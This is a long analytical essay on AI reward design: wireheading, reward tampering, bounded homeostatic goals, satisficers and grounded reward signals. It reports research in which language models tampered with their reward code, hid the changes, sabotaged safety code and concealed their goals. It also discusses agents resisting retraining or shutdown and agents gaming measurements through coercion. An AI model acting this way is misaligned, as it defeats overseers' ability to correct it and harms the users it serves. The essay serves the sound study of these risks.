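This protection depends on the agent never trying the shortcut. The rats with electrodes had already felt the current, and anyone who takes the drug once may start to value it. An agent that explores at random could find its reward button before learning any reason to leave it alone. Turner accepts this and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

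An agent with goals other than reward may still want control of the signal. Byrnes compares the process that corrects an agent's desires to a demon that edits them. Few parents would let someone edit away their love for their children, and an agent that understood its training could object to being trained for the same reason. Byrnes expects such an agent to sabotage the process by default. It might seize the reward button to protect its goals from change, and from the outside this could look much like seeking reward.

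### Must a capable agent think about reward?

In response to the argument that trained agents don't seek reward, Cohen imagines an agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar video games and can play each one 50 times. To do well, it must test ideas about what raises the score and then act on the best one. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward, and argues that an agent that finds the strategy effective in new games would discover that it works elsewhere too.

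The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to reason about where reward comes from, but not that it wants a high reward for its own sake. People also use the score to figure out an unfamiliar game, yet many would have no interest in a cheat code that set the score to a million, because they treat it as evidence of how well they are playing.

Cohen could reply that people already have an idea of what playing well means. He explains human restraint in general this way, arguing that evolution built many goals directly into the brain. For example, sexual attraction often begins before any sexual experience that could have rewarded it. If he is right, the way people treat drugs is weak evidence about an artificial agent whose goals all come from reward. Byrnes's explanation doesn't need inborn goals, because it relies only on the order in which an agent learns to predict its rewards.

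Language models fit neither picture neatly. Before any reinforcement learning, they have learned from text what people usually mean by "writing a program" or "answering a question". They also usually stop learning from reward when their training ends. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure of success by which it learns to aim for them. After training ends, an agent only chooses actions, while an agent that keeps learning, as people do, also keeps revising what it aims for. A deployed model with fixed weights may get no reward, so if it has learned to seek reward, it can only act in ways it thinks would score well.

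### Changing the reward function or changing its inputs

Designers could also try to remove the motive for tampering, but the measures needed depend on what the agent can alter. The cleaning robot earns one point for each clean tile its camera shows. It could rewrite its scoring program to award 1,000 points per clean tile, which changes the reward function. Or it could hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, which leaves the function unchanged but gives it a false input.

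For the first kind of tampering, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a principle called current-reward-function optimization. The agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. Here are three plans for a room with ten dirty tiles:

| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Score under the current function |
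| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean all ten tiles | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the program, then clean one tile | 1,000 | 1 |
| Hold up a photograph of ten clean tiles | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximizes the reward it will receive rewrites the program. Under the principle, that plan scores only 1, so a robot that follows the principle has no reason to choose it.

The photograph still works, because the current function counts clean tiles in the camera image, and the image shows ten. The robot may well prefer this to cleaning, since holding up a photograph takes less effort. Cohen considers this the more serious problem. He even doubts that a planning agent would try to change a reward function it already knows, because the agent need not include that function in its model of the world and so would see no way to alter it.

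One remedy is to calculate the reward from what the agent believes about the floor instead of from the image. A photograph wouldn't make the robot believe the floor is any cleaner, so the trick would earn nothing. Bill Hibbard defends this approach in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* and compares it to judging a choice by what a person cares about now, such as health and relationships.

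The agent then needs an accurate model of the world. Cohen objects that designers can't write one by hand, and that an agent that learns its own model will again have to consider the hypothesis that its goal concerns the camera. Hibbard responds to the general worry by arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

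A robot could have an excellent model of the house and still not know which part of it the designer means by "clean." Its beliefs are also stored in memory, so it could try to alter them instead of the image.

Judging plans by the current function creates another difficulty if the designers want to change that function. Retraining the cleaning robot as a cook would leave fewer tiles clean, which the current function scores lower, so the robot has a reason to prevent the retraining. Designers can remove that reason by making the robot plan as though its function will never change, but then it won't prepare for the change either. Judging plans by the current function also doesn't help if that function was wrong from the start, since the CoastRunners boat could do so perfectly and keep circling the lagoon.

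### What trained agents have done

The best-known early example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of its training levels. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right and often passed the coin on the way. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used those skills for something other than reaching the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

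That agent could not alter its reward. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would alter its reward if it could. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with mild forms of cheating such as flattery. They then placed it in a setting it had never encountered in training, where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

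The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Turner counts the result in his favor because the model left an openly flawed reward function alone in nearly every trial. But the model did tamper with it in a few trials, even though training had rewarded only milder cheating. Those few cases don't establish that the model wanted reward, since it could have learned a general habit of looking for shortcuts.

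Researchers at Anthropic reported a broader effect in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that allowed those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in tests unrelated to its training. When asked to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to conceal them in about half its responses.

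The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The reward favored the same cheating under both sets of instructions, so it can't explain this drop. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to act like a system that deceives people only when its cheating violates its instructions. The experiment made cheating easy to discover, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen in ordinary training.

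Once a model has learned to cheat, asking it to stop may not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the rates of reward hacking on one task under different prompts. The rate was 80 percent with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70 percent. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent.

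Turner points out that most reward hacking of this kind involves finding an unintended way to pass a test, not interfering with the reward. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to targeting the reward signal, if METR is right that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. But their interest in the scorer could reflect either a desire for a high score or a learned habit of finding out how a task is graded.

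A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward," it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating how people write about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. Turner proposes testing this more directly by giving a model a clear choice between the reward and the task. To refute his prediction, a model that nobody had trained or told to maximize reward would have to both choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and try to influence the signal itself.

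### What a correct reward leaves open

In every CoinRun training level, the agent earned a reward for getting the coin, as the designers intended. Running to the right earned the same rewards, so they gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. Which goal it learned depended on which one it found easier to learn.

In that case, the designers could distinguish the goals by moving the coin, but they can't distinguish a desire to do the task from a desire for the reward signal in the same way. Suppose the cleaning robot holds up its photograph during training, and the designers notice and give it zero. That reward is correct, and it makes the robot less likely to use the photograph again. But it fits "raise the number you receive" just as well as "clean the floor," because the photograph failed to raise the number. The robot might learn to clean, or to use only tricks that the designers won't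 notice. An agent that wants the number can treat any number the designers send as the measure of its success.

Designers therefore have to influence the learned goal through more than the reward. They can choose what the agent learns before reinforcement learning starts, prevent it from altering the signal early on, and change the instructions it receives during training. Changing the instructions made a large difference in Anthropic's experiment. To check which goal the agent learned, designers need situations where doing the task and raising the signal require different actions, and where the agent doesn't suspect that anyone will notice its choice.

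## Would an AI system with bounded needs be safer than one that maximizes a score?

If designers can't tell which goal an agent has learned, they might at least want one that does little harm when the agent pursues it hard. Some researchers propose giving artificial agents several needs with set points instead of a score to maximize, so that an agent turns to something else once a need is met, as an animal does when it has eaten enough. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, could always score more by hitting another target. A need could be for charge in the agent's own battery, or for something people care about, such as a clean floor.

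### Reasons to stop and to balance

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has argued since 2017 for giving AI systems bounded needs instead of a score to maximize. His essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* combines blog posts from 2017 and 2018, which proposed homeostatic goals as a way to make AI less dangerous and easier to interrupt and correct.

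Suppose a household robot's battery is 3 units short of its set point and the floor is 1 unit short of clean. If the drive is the sum of the squared shortfalls, it starts at 10. One unit of charging lowers it by 5 and one unit of cleaning lowers it by 1, so the robot charges first. When both are 1 unit short, the two jobs matter equally, and when both reach their set points, more of either would lower the reward. A robot that earned a fixed number of points per unit would have no reason to switch or stop, so it would spend all its time on whichever job earned points faster.

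Set points could also have helped the recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Its designers rewarded only revenue and engagement, but it did the most good when all four attributes, including diversity and well-being, were at 5. With set points of 5 for revenue and engagement, the system would have had no reason to raise them further. With set points of 7, it would have reduced diversity and well-being to about 1 each, for a total of 16, no better than at the start. So the designers would have needed to know roughly how much revenue and engagement was enough.

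Some objectives, such as profit, have no natural level that counts as enough. For these, *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) recommends diminishing returns, so that each further gain counts for less and the agent has a reason to attend to something else. The paper treats safety objectives as soft constraints. An agent may trade them off a little, but their weight should grow steeply as the agent moves further from the safe range.

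Pihlakas built eight main test environments on these principles, extending a set of grid worlds from DeepMind. In one, the agent loses points for having too little or too much food or drink, and gains points without limit for collecting gold. The environment records each score separately, so points gained from gold can't hide points lost to thirst. In another, food grows back more slowly when little is left and never returns once the agent has eaten all of it. Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimization and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

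### Language models with set points

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect set points when told the rules. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played four simple text games. Each game lasted 100 steps, and each model had ten runs. At every step, the model saw the rules, the full record of earlier steps and its latest scores, and replied with one or two numbers.

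In the simplest game, the model had to keep a level near a target. At each step the level changed by a random amount between −5 and +3, so it fell by 1 on average. The model could add any amount, and each unit it added earned 1 point. But once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance, so it lost 110 points if the level was 11 units too high. A second game had two independent levels like this. A third had a resource that grew back faster when the model left more of it. In the fourth, the model divided ten units per step between two stocks with diminishing returns. With 120 units in each stock, adding five to each earned about 8.2 points, while adding all ten to one earned 8.0 points, minus a penalty of 4 for imbalance.

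The models often played sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. In some runs, they pushed a level far past its target, sometimes by increasing amounts. With two objectives, they tended to pursue one and neglect the other, even when the penalties outweighed the gains. They could wait for a single level to fall back by itself, but often failed to when there were two, even though the levels didn't affect each other.

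Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the models to runaway optimizers, but they also suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier moves, which fill much of the record they see. A model that has added 5, then 6, then 7 may add 8 because 8 continues the pattern. The researchers identified the failures by reading the logs, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart that way. The results suggest that explaining a set point is not enough to make a model keep to it, at least for two models now well behind the best ones. Because the researchers didn't train the models on these scores, the results don't show what training on a homeostatic reward would produce.

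### The limit on total reward

The total reward an agent can earn is limited under a homeostatic reward, unlike under an ordinary score. Each reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. If the drive goes from 9 to 4, then up to 6, then down to 0, the rewards are 5, −2 and 6. They add up to 9, the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate drive levels cancel.

Discounting doesn't raise this limit. As in the proof of Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, the discounted total reward is the starting drive minus a weighted sum of the later drives. A drive can't be negative, so the agent can't earn a total greater than the starting drive.

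This is also true of an agent that tampers with its needs. If it finds a way to set them all to zero, the next drive is zero, the lowest value the formula allows. Since tampering can earn so little reward, one might expect it to do little damage.

### Agents that could reset their needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, open a locked door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares. The task reward for finishing falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.1 at the time limit.

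The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew a little at every step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door lowered the matching need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent's reward was the task reward plus the fall in drive. In some runs, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to zero.

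Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each run lasted 2 million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end. The DoorKey runs used two rates at which the needs grew, each with and without normalization, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

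| Task | Need growth per step | Normalization | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The reset also made agents with needs do worse than agents without them. With normalization on, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when they had only the task reward, in all 20 when the slower-growing needs were added, and in 1 when the reset was added as well.

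All 80 DoorKey agents with the reset pressed it more than five times per episode, but on a minority of their steps. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19 to 27 percent at the faster rate. Their choices were close to random overall. They picked up the key in most episodes, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent and usually wandered until time ran out. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that the agents failed to learn the task, rather than that they learned to tamper.

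### Was giving up the better policy?

Under this reward, solving the task was still much better than wandering. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so the limit above caps its total at 0.75. In a DoorKey layout where the shortest solution takes 17 steps, the median, an agent that presses the reset once and then goes straight to the goal gets 0.75 immediately and about 0.82 for the goal after discounting. Its total is about 1.57, minus a small amount for needs that grow on the way.

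Metoyer computed such routes for 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, the best route always returned at least 1.462 and used the reset once or twice. The trained DoorKey agents averaged about 0.7 on the same layouts. The boat in CoastRunners earned more reward by misbehaving than human players got, but these agents missed most of the available reward, so the fault lay with the learning and not with the objective. Metoyer calculated the routes after the experiments, for an agent that can see the whole grid.

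One possible explanation is that the reset made near-random behavior too rewarding. Random presses keep the needs low, and the trained agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum reward available from their needs. Each press is also rewarded immediately, while an agent that moves at random rarely reaches the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation directly, but the logs are consistent with it. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but only 7 of the 77 that later failed had begun to learn the task.

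Penalizing each press of the reset solved the problem once the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. At 0.1, all 20 did, although they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would succeed at 0.1. In a smaller grid, where the best policy can be calculated exactly, pressing stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011, so success returned once the penalty had passed that point. But designers can penalize a reset only if they know it exists and can detect each use, so an agent that discovered one by itself might not face any penalty.

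In DoorKey with normalization on, some agents without a reset also repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to satisfy the need to pick things up. None did this at the slowest growth rates, but 9 of 20 did at a rate of 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This reduced their reward because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. The behavior never lasted in KeyCorridor, where every agent without a reset solved the task. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus per event, which had no upper limit, all 20 agents exploited it, making nearly 300 pick-ups per episode.

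The study is a single-author preprint covering two small tasks and one algorithm, PPO. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO rewards random behavior, a setting that could matter a great deal here. The results did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses made in advance. One was that needs that grow back would make agents learn faster by creating urgency. Agents with growing needs took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. The needs apparently helped by rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door, which is ordinary reward shaping.

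### Does having enough remove the motive for power?

These agents were useless but harmless. A more capable agent with satisfied needs might use its spare time to make sure they stay satisfied, just as squirrels store food for the winter even though they can eat only so much. Suppose a system has a 0.99 probability of getting through each day with its needs met, and controlling a second power supply would raise that to 0.999. The second supply wouldn't improve the best possible outcome, but it would raise the chance of getting through 100 days without a failure from 37 to 90 percent.

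A set point also limits how good things can get, but not how bad. With a squared drive, a 1 percent chance of being 10 units short carries the same average penalty as being 1 unit short for certain, so a planner may put a lot of effort into preventing rare disasters. The agent's reward in Cohen's magic box argument is also capped at 1, but he still expects the agent to keep using more energy to protect its camera.

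Defenders of bounded goals can reply that the motive is at least much weaker. Over a single day, perfect security would raise the system's chance of success by only 0.01. If seizing the power supply carried a 2 percent risk that people would switch the system off, its chance of success would fall from 0.99 to 0.98 × 0.999, or about 0.979, so it would do better to leave the power supply alone. A system that expected a thousandfold increase in an unbounded score would take the same risk.

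That reply depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over 100 days, the same attempt to take control raises its chance of success from 37 to 89 percent, even with the 2 percent risk. The risk would also shrink as the system became more capable. Bounded needs therefore protect best when the task is short, the needs are easy to meet, and taking control is dangerous or requires many resources.

A homeostatic learner still maximizes a quantity, but one with an upper limit. A satisficer instead accepts any plan that is good enough. With a threshold of 0.95, it could accept the ordinary plan at 0.99 and stop looking. In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this would not make it safe, because it could reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer or building one, and nothing in its criterion rules that out. If its current plans fall short, it may even have a reason to do so.

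One response is that a satisficer can accept a plan to rewrite itself without seeking one out. If it considers simple, familiar plans first, it will usually stop at one of them long before it reaches a plan to rewrite itself. But then its safety comes from the order in which it considers plans, which the threshold doesn't determine. A satisficer that picked at random from every plan above 0.95 could choose a terrible one.

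Turner has studied which goals lead agents to seek power, and his results cover some kinds of satisficer. Suppose an agent accepts only one of ten outcomes, and nine of the ten require a certain resource. Of the ten goals the agent could have, nine require it to get the resource. Designers don't pick goals at random, though, and can choose one that needs few resources. Turner also doubts that these arguments apply to the real-world behavior people usually call satisficing.

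Another approach limits how hard an agent searches for the best action. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in the mid-2010s, starts from a safe source of actions, such as what people would ordinarily do, and picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent. If people would take some disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000. This guarantee holds even if the goal has no upper limit. But the risk adds up over many decisions, and 10,000 decisions at that rate would bring a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

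### A stake in survival

Some researchers want artificial agents to have needs for a different reason. In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials and giving them the goal of keeping themselves in working order. People often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals those are. A robot that could be damaged and had to look after itself would have at least one goal of its own. Its need would go further than keeping a battery at a set point, because running low would damage the abilities it needs to recharge.

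Damasio also co-wrote a paper that makes this an argument about safety. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) begins with two conditions. The agent is part of its world, so events can change its sensors, its limbs and even its policy. It is also mortal, so it must work to avoid drifting toward states from which it can't recover.

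Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent would learn to preserve its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect the future. Empowerment is zero when no action makes any difference. An agent trying to keep many options open over a long period would need an accurate model of itself and of others. It would often do better by cooperating, because others can share resources and information. They suggest that it might eventually treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. They also expect it to be wary of irreversible actions.

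Empowerment, however, is very close to the power-seeking that people worry about in AI systems. Unlike hunger, the desire for more options has no obvious point at which the agent has enough. So a proposal that starts from homeostasis ends up with a second, open-ended motive. Caution about irreversible actions might not protect people either, because permanently disabling an off switch is irreversible but would leave the agent with more options than before.

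The case for cooperation also requires agents to depend on each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues say cooperation can widen everyone's options when agents are sufficiently interdependent. A robot that needs people to repair it has a reason to keep them well. If it learned to repair itself, it would lose that reason.

### Coupled needs

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents with needs help each other. Their simplest simulation is modeled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent eats. An episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

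Yoshida and Man compared a Possessor with only its own needs, one that could also see the Partner's energy, one whose drive included the Partner's, and one with both features. When the researchers coupled the needs, the Possessor's drive was

D = its own drive + 0.5 × the Partner's drive

An agent's own drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.0 when it was low. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing food lowers the Possessor's coupled drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.5. Passing also leaves the Possessor with a 10 percent chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its drive by about 0.3 on average, so passing is worthwhile. Without the coupling, passing would only raise the Possessor's expected drive. If both are low, eating lowers the coupled drive by 2.95 and passing lowers it by about 1.5, so the Possessor feeds itself first.

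In 20 runs per condition, the agents behaved as this calculation suggests. Possessors with only their own needs rarely passed food, and seeing the Partner's energy made little difference. With coupled needs, both agents stayed alive much longer. Possessors with coupled needs that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food more selectively. The same pattern held in two larger environments. In one, an agent that ran too low on energy could no longer move, and its partner learned to bring it food.

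In these experiments, agents helped their partners because the researchers had added the partner's need to each agent's own drive. Vulnerable bodies and a shared world were not enough to produce helping. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the result as support for extending an agent's sense of self to include others. The result also counts against the idea that care would develop without anyone building it in, although these agents had few ways to benefit from a healthy partner.

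Outside a simulation, an agent can't observe another agent's needs directly. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned how its own expressions related to its energy, then used that relationship to interpret the Partner's expressions. In one environment, episodes lasted about 2,800 steps on average when agents had learned to interpret expressions this way and also had the coupling, compared with about 340 when they could interpret expressions but had no coupling.

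This worked because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way, which a robot and a person would not. The approach also creates a new proxy, because a robot whose drive depends on how distressed a person looks could lower that drive by helping the person or by only making them look calmer.

### Would such agents resist shutdown?

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. But the first point compares two dangers and reduces neither, and the second is an untested hope. Their definitions make the problem worse because they count a state as terminal if the agent can't escape it on its own, even if someone else could restart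 it. An agent that avoids terminal states therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Needs alone don't give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The most it can still earn from a homeostatic reward is its current drive, which is zero when all its needs are at their set points. An agent in that state loses nothing if shutdown simply ends the rewards. An agent with a drive of 9 could still gain up to 9, so it might have a reason to eat before someone switches it off. If an agent's needs are going to grow and it can't meet them, its future rewards add up to less than zero, and it would do better to stop immediately.

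Designers might not want a robot that switches itself off whenever work gets hard. They could add a penalty for stopping, or count the dead battery of a switched-off robot as a large unmet need. Either change would give the agent a reason to preserve itself, and so to resist shutdown. Designers can therefore use set points without making an agent value its own survival, if they are careful about how they score the end of an episode.

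Coupled needs could also restore the motive to avoid shutdown. If someone switched off the Possessor, the Partner would go hungry. A Possessor whose drive included the Partner's hunger after the shutdown would have a reason to stay on, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

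## Can measurements taken from the world replace an objective set by researchers?

Agents with set points still need someone to choose the set points. Some leading reinforcement learning researchers hope to reduce the need for such choices by using grounded signals as reward. These are measurements taken from the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result, that replace a person's judgment of what the agent produced. The idea builds on an earlier argument that almost any reward could make an agent intelligent.

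### One simple reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities all serve the maximization of reward. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about the locations. These abilities don't need separate rewards, because reducing hunger in a forest requires all of them.

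Even a strange reward can demand a wide range of abilities. An agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, cut new pebbles from quarried rock or set up a company to collect as many as possible. Silver and colleagues therefore expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for winning at Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end, and it discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. But AlphaZero could play millions of short games against itself, while a pebble company might take years to produce results. Silver and colleagues accept that games are much narrower than the natural world, and they don't guarantee that an agent could learn fast enough.

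Hunger has also never led squirrels to build machines for harvesting nuts. The hypothesis allows for this because it concerns agents that are good at maximizing reward, and a squirrel's brain limits what it can learn. But then an agent's capacity to learn explains much of its intelligence, which leaves less for the reward to explain.

The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* is about the abilities an agent gains by pursuing any one goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about the goals that rewards can express. It leaves open what the agent does with those abilities. The pebble collector would use its powers of persuasion to get pebbles, and it might dig up a beach that people wanted to keep. Even if nearly any reward can produce a capable agent, designers still have to choose the reward carefully to get an agent they want. Another example in the paper is a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness,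 which a person could judge by occasional inspection, according to a footnote.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Four years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton considered where such rewards might come from. They argue that AI systems have learned mostly from human data and will need to learn from their own experience to go much further. One obstacle they see is that experts typically rate an agent's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent that learns from these ratings can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. For example, if a coach gives an unusual training plan a low rating because it looks silly, the agent learns to avoid it, even if the plan would have worked.

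Silver and Sutton want to base rewards on the results of an agent's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent that designs materials from their measured strength. People can also supply signals grounded in results. For example, someone who eats a cake can report that it was tasty, whereas an expert who rates the recipe has to predict how the cake will taste.

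"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, as an early example of learning from experience. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. This is a nearly ideal case of a grounded signal, because a proof that passes the check proves the stated theorem, but people still decide which theorems are worth proving.

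Most measurements match an objective imperfectly. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. But those levels depend on oceans, forests and billions of people, so a single experiment would have no detectable effect on them. Designers would probably have to reward something the agent affects more directly, such as the emissions of one factory. The agent could then earn reward by moving production to another factory, without reducing total emissions.

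### A reward function for each user

An agent that pursues one fixed signal can't serve users who want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that adapts to each user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

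The user can also report how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust the reward function. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. They give no formula, but a simple version for fitness would be

R = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps

At the lower level, the agent learns whatever behavior earns the most R. At the upper level, the system changes the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to make the user more satisfied with that behavior. The user needs to answer only occasionally, because a watch can supply the other numbers all day.

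Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward had the same structure, but it used fitness instead of the user's satisfaction. So the scheme still has an objective that comes from a person, although the agent learns mostly from measurements.

### Choices in the fitness example

Each measurement in the fitness example also involves choices that the watch can't make.

| Signal | What the watch records | What somebody has to decide |
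| --- | --- | --- |
| Resting heart rate | The pulse of a person at rest | When a lower rate stops being better, since some illnesses and medicines also slow the heart |
| Sleep | Hours that look like sleep, judged from signs such as stillness and pulse | How much sleep is enough, and whether sleep from a sedative counts |
| Steps | Movements that resemble walking | Whether to give any credit for swimming or lifting weights |

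Somebody also has to set the weights. Suppose the reward is 1 point per 1,000 steps plus 1 point per hour of sleep, and heart rate stays the same. A day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 18 points. If the user gets up two hours earlier and walks 4,000 more steps, the day earns 14 + 6 = 20, so the agent recommends less sleep. At 3 points per hour of sleep, the totals are 34 and 32, so the agent recommends the full 8 hours. The recommendation changes at 2 points per hour, and nothing in the watch's data shows whether the weight should be above or below that.

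In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the network could learn from the user's feedback how much weight to give each measurement. Developers would still choose which sensors to connect, how to train the network and when to ask whether the user is satisfied. The timing could matter a lot, because a user may dislike a hard exercise plan after a week and be glad of it after six months.

Measurements can replace an expert's verdict on each piece of advice, which helps if the expert would have rejected good ideas. But someone still has to decide what to measure and how much each measurement should count.

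### How an agent could game the measurements

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly through reinforcement learning. But his *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) argues that their plan for controlling it would fail. A capable fitness agent could strap the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker counted two steps per second, it would record 172,800 a day, worth about 173 points in the example above. The agent could also drug the user to make them sleep longer, or force them to exercise under threat of death.

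These tricks need different remedies. With the paint shaker, the step count is false, so a better sensor could help. With forced exercise, the count is accurate and the user may become fitter, but the reward leaves out the user's freedom. Byrnes's Spanish example has the same problem on a larger scale. An agent with five years to raise an exam result could steal money to pay for tutors and research, or bribe the examiners.

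Silver has suggested that feedback would prevent such outcomes. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines a system whose overall goal is human well-being and that changes course when people show distress. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that distress and satisfaction also have to reach the system as measurements. An agent could raise its score by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by changing them so that they showed less distress.

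Byrnes also thinks that an agent can understand distress without caring about it. In his example, an observer can learn what a man waiting in line for ice cream wants, and how he gets it, without wanting to join the line or help him. Most people have social instincts that make them care about others, and language models pick up many human tendencies from text. An agent that learned mainly from its own experience would have neither source of concern for others, unless its designers found a reward that could supply one.

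Byrnes illustrates the two-level scheme with a reward function that has 100 adjustable weights, and he calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit." If every setting of the weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

The argument is strong against a weighted sum of sensor readings but less certain against the neural network that Silver and Sutton propose, which could take the user's conversations into account and might learn to penalize coercion. Byrnes acknowledges that their description is vague and that he may have misread it. But Silver and Sutton haven't shown that the network would still recognize coercion after an agent had searched hard for ways to avoid the penalty. The worst outcomes also require an agent that can take many kinds of action in the world. A fitness app that only sends messages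 can't imprison anyone, though it could nag or mislead.

### Correcting the reward step by step

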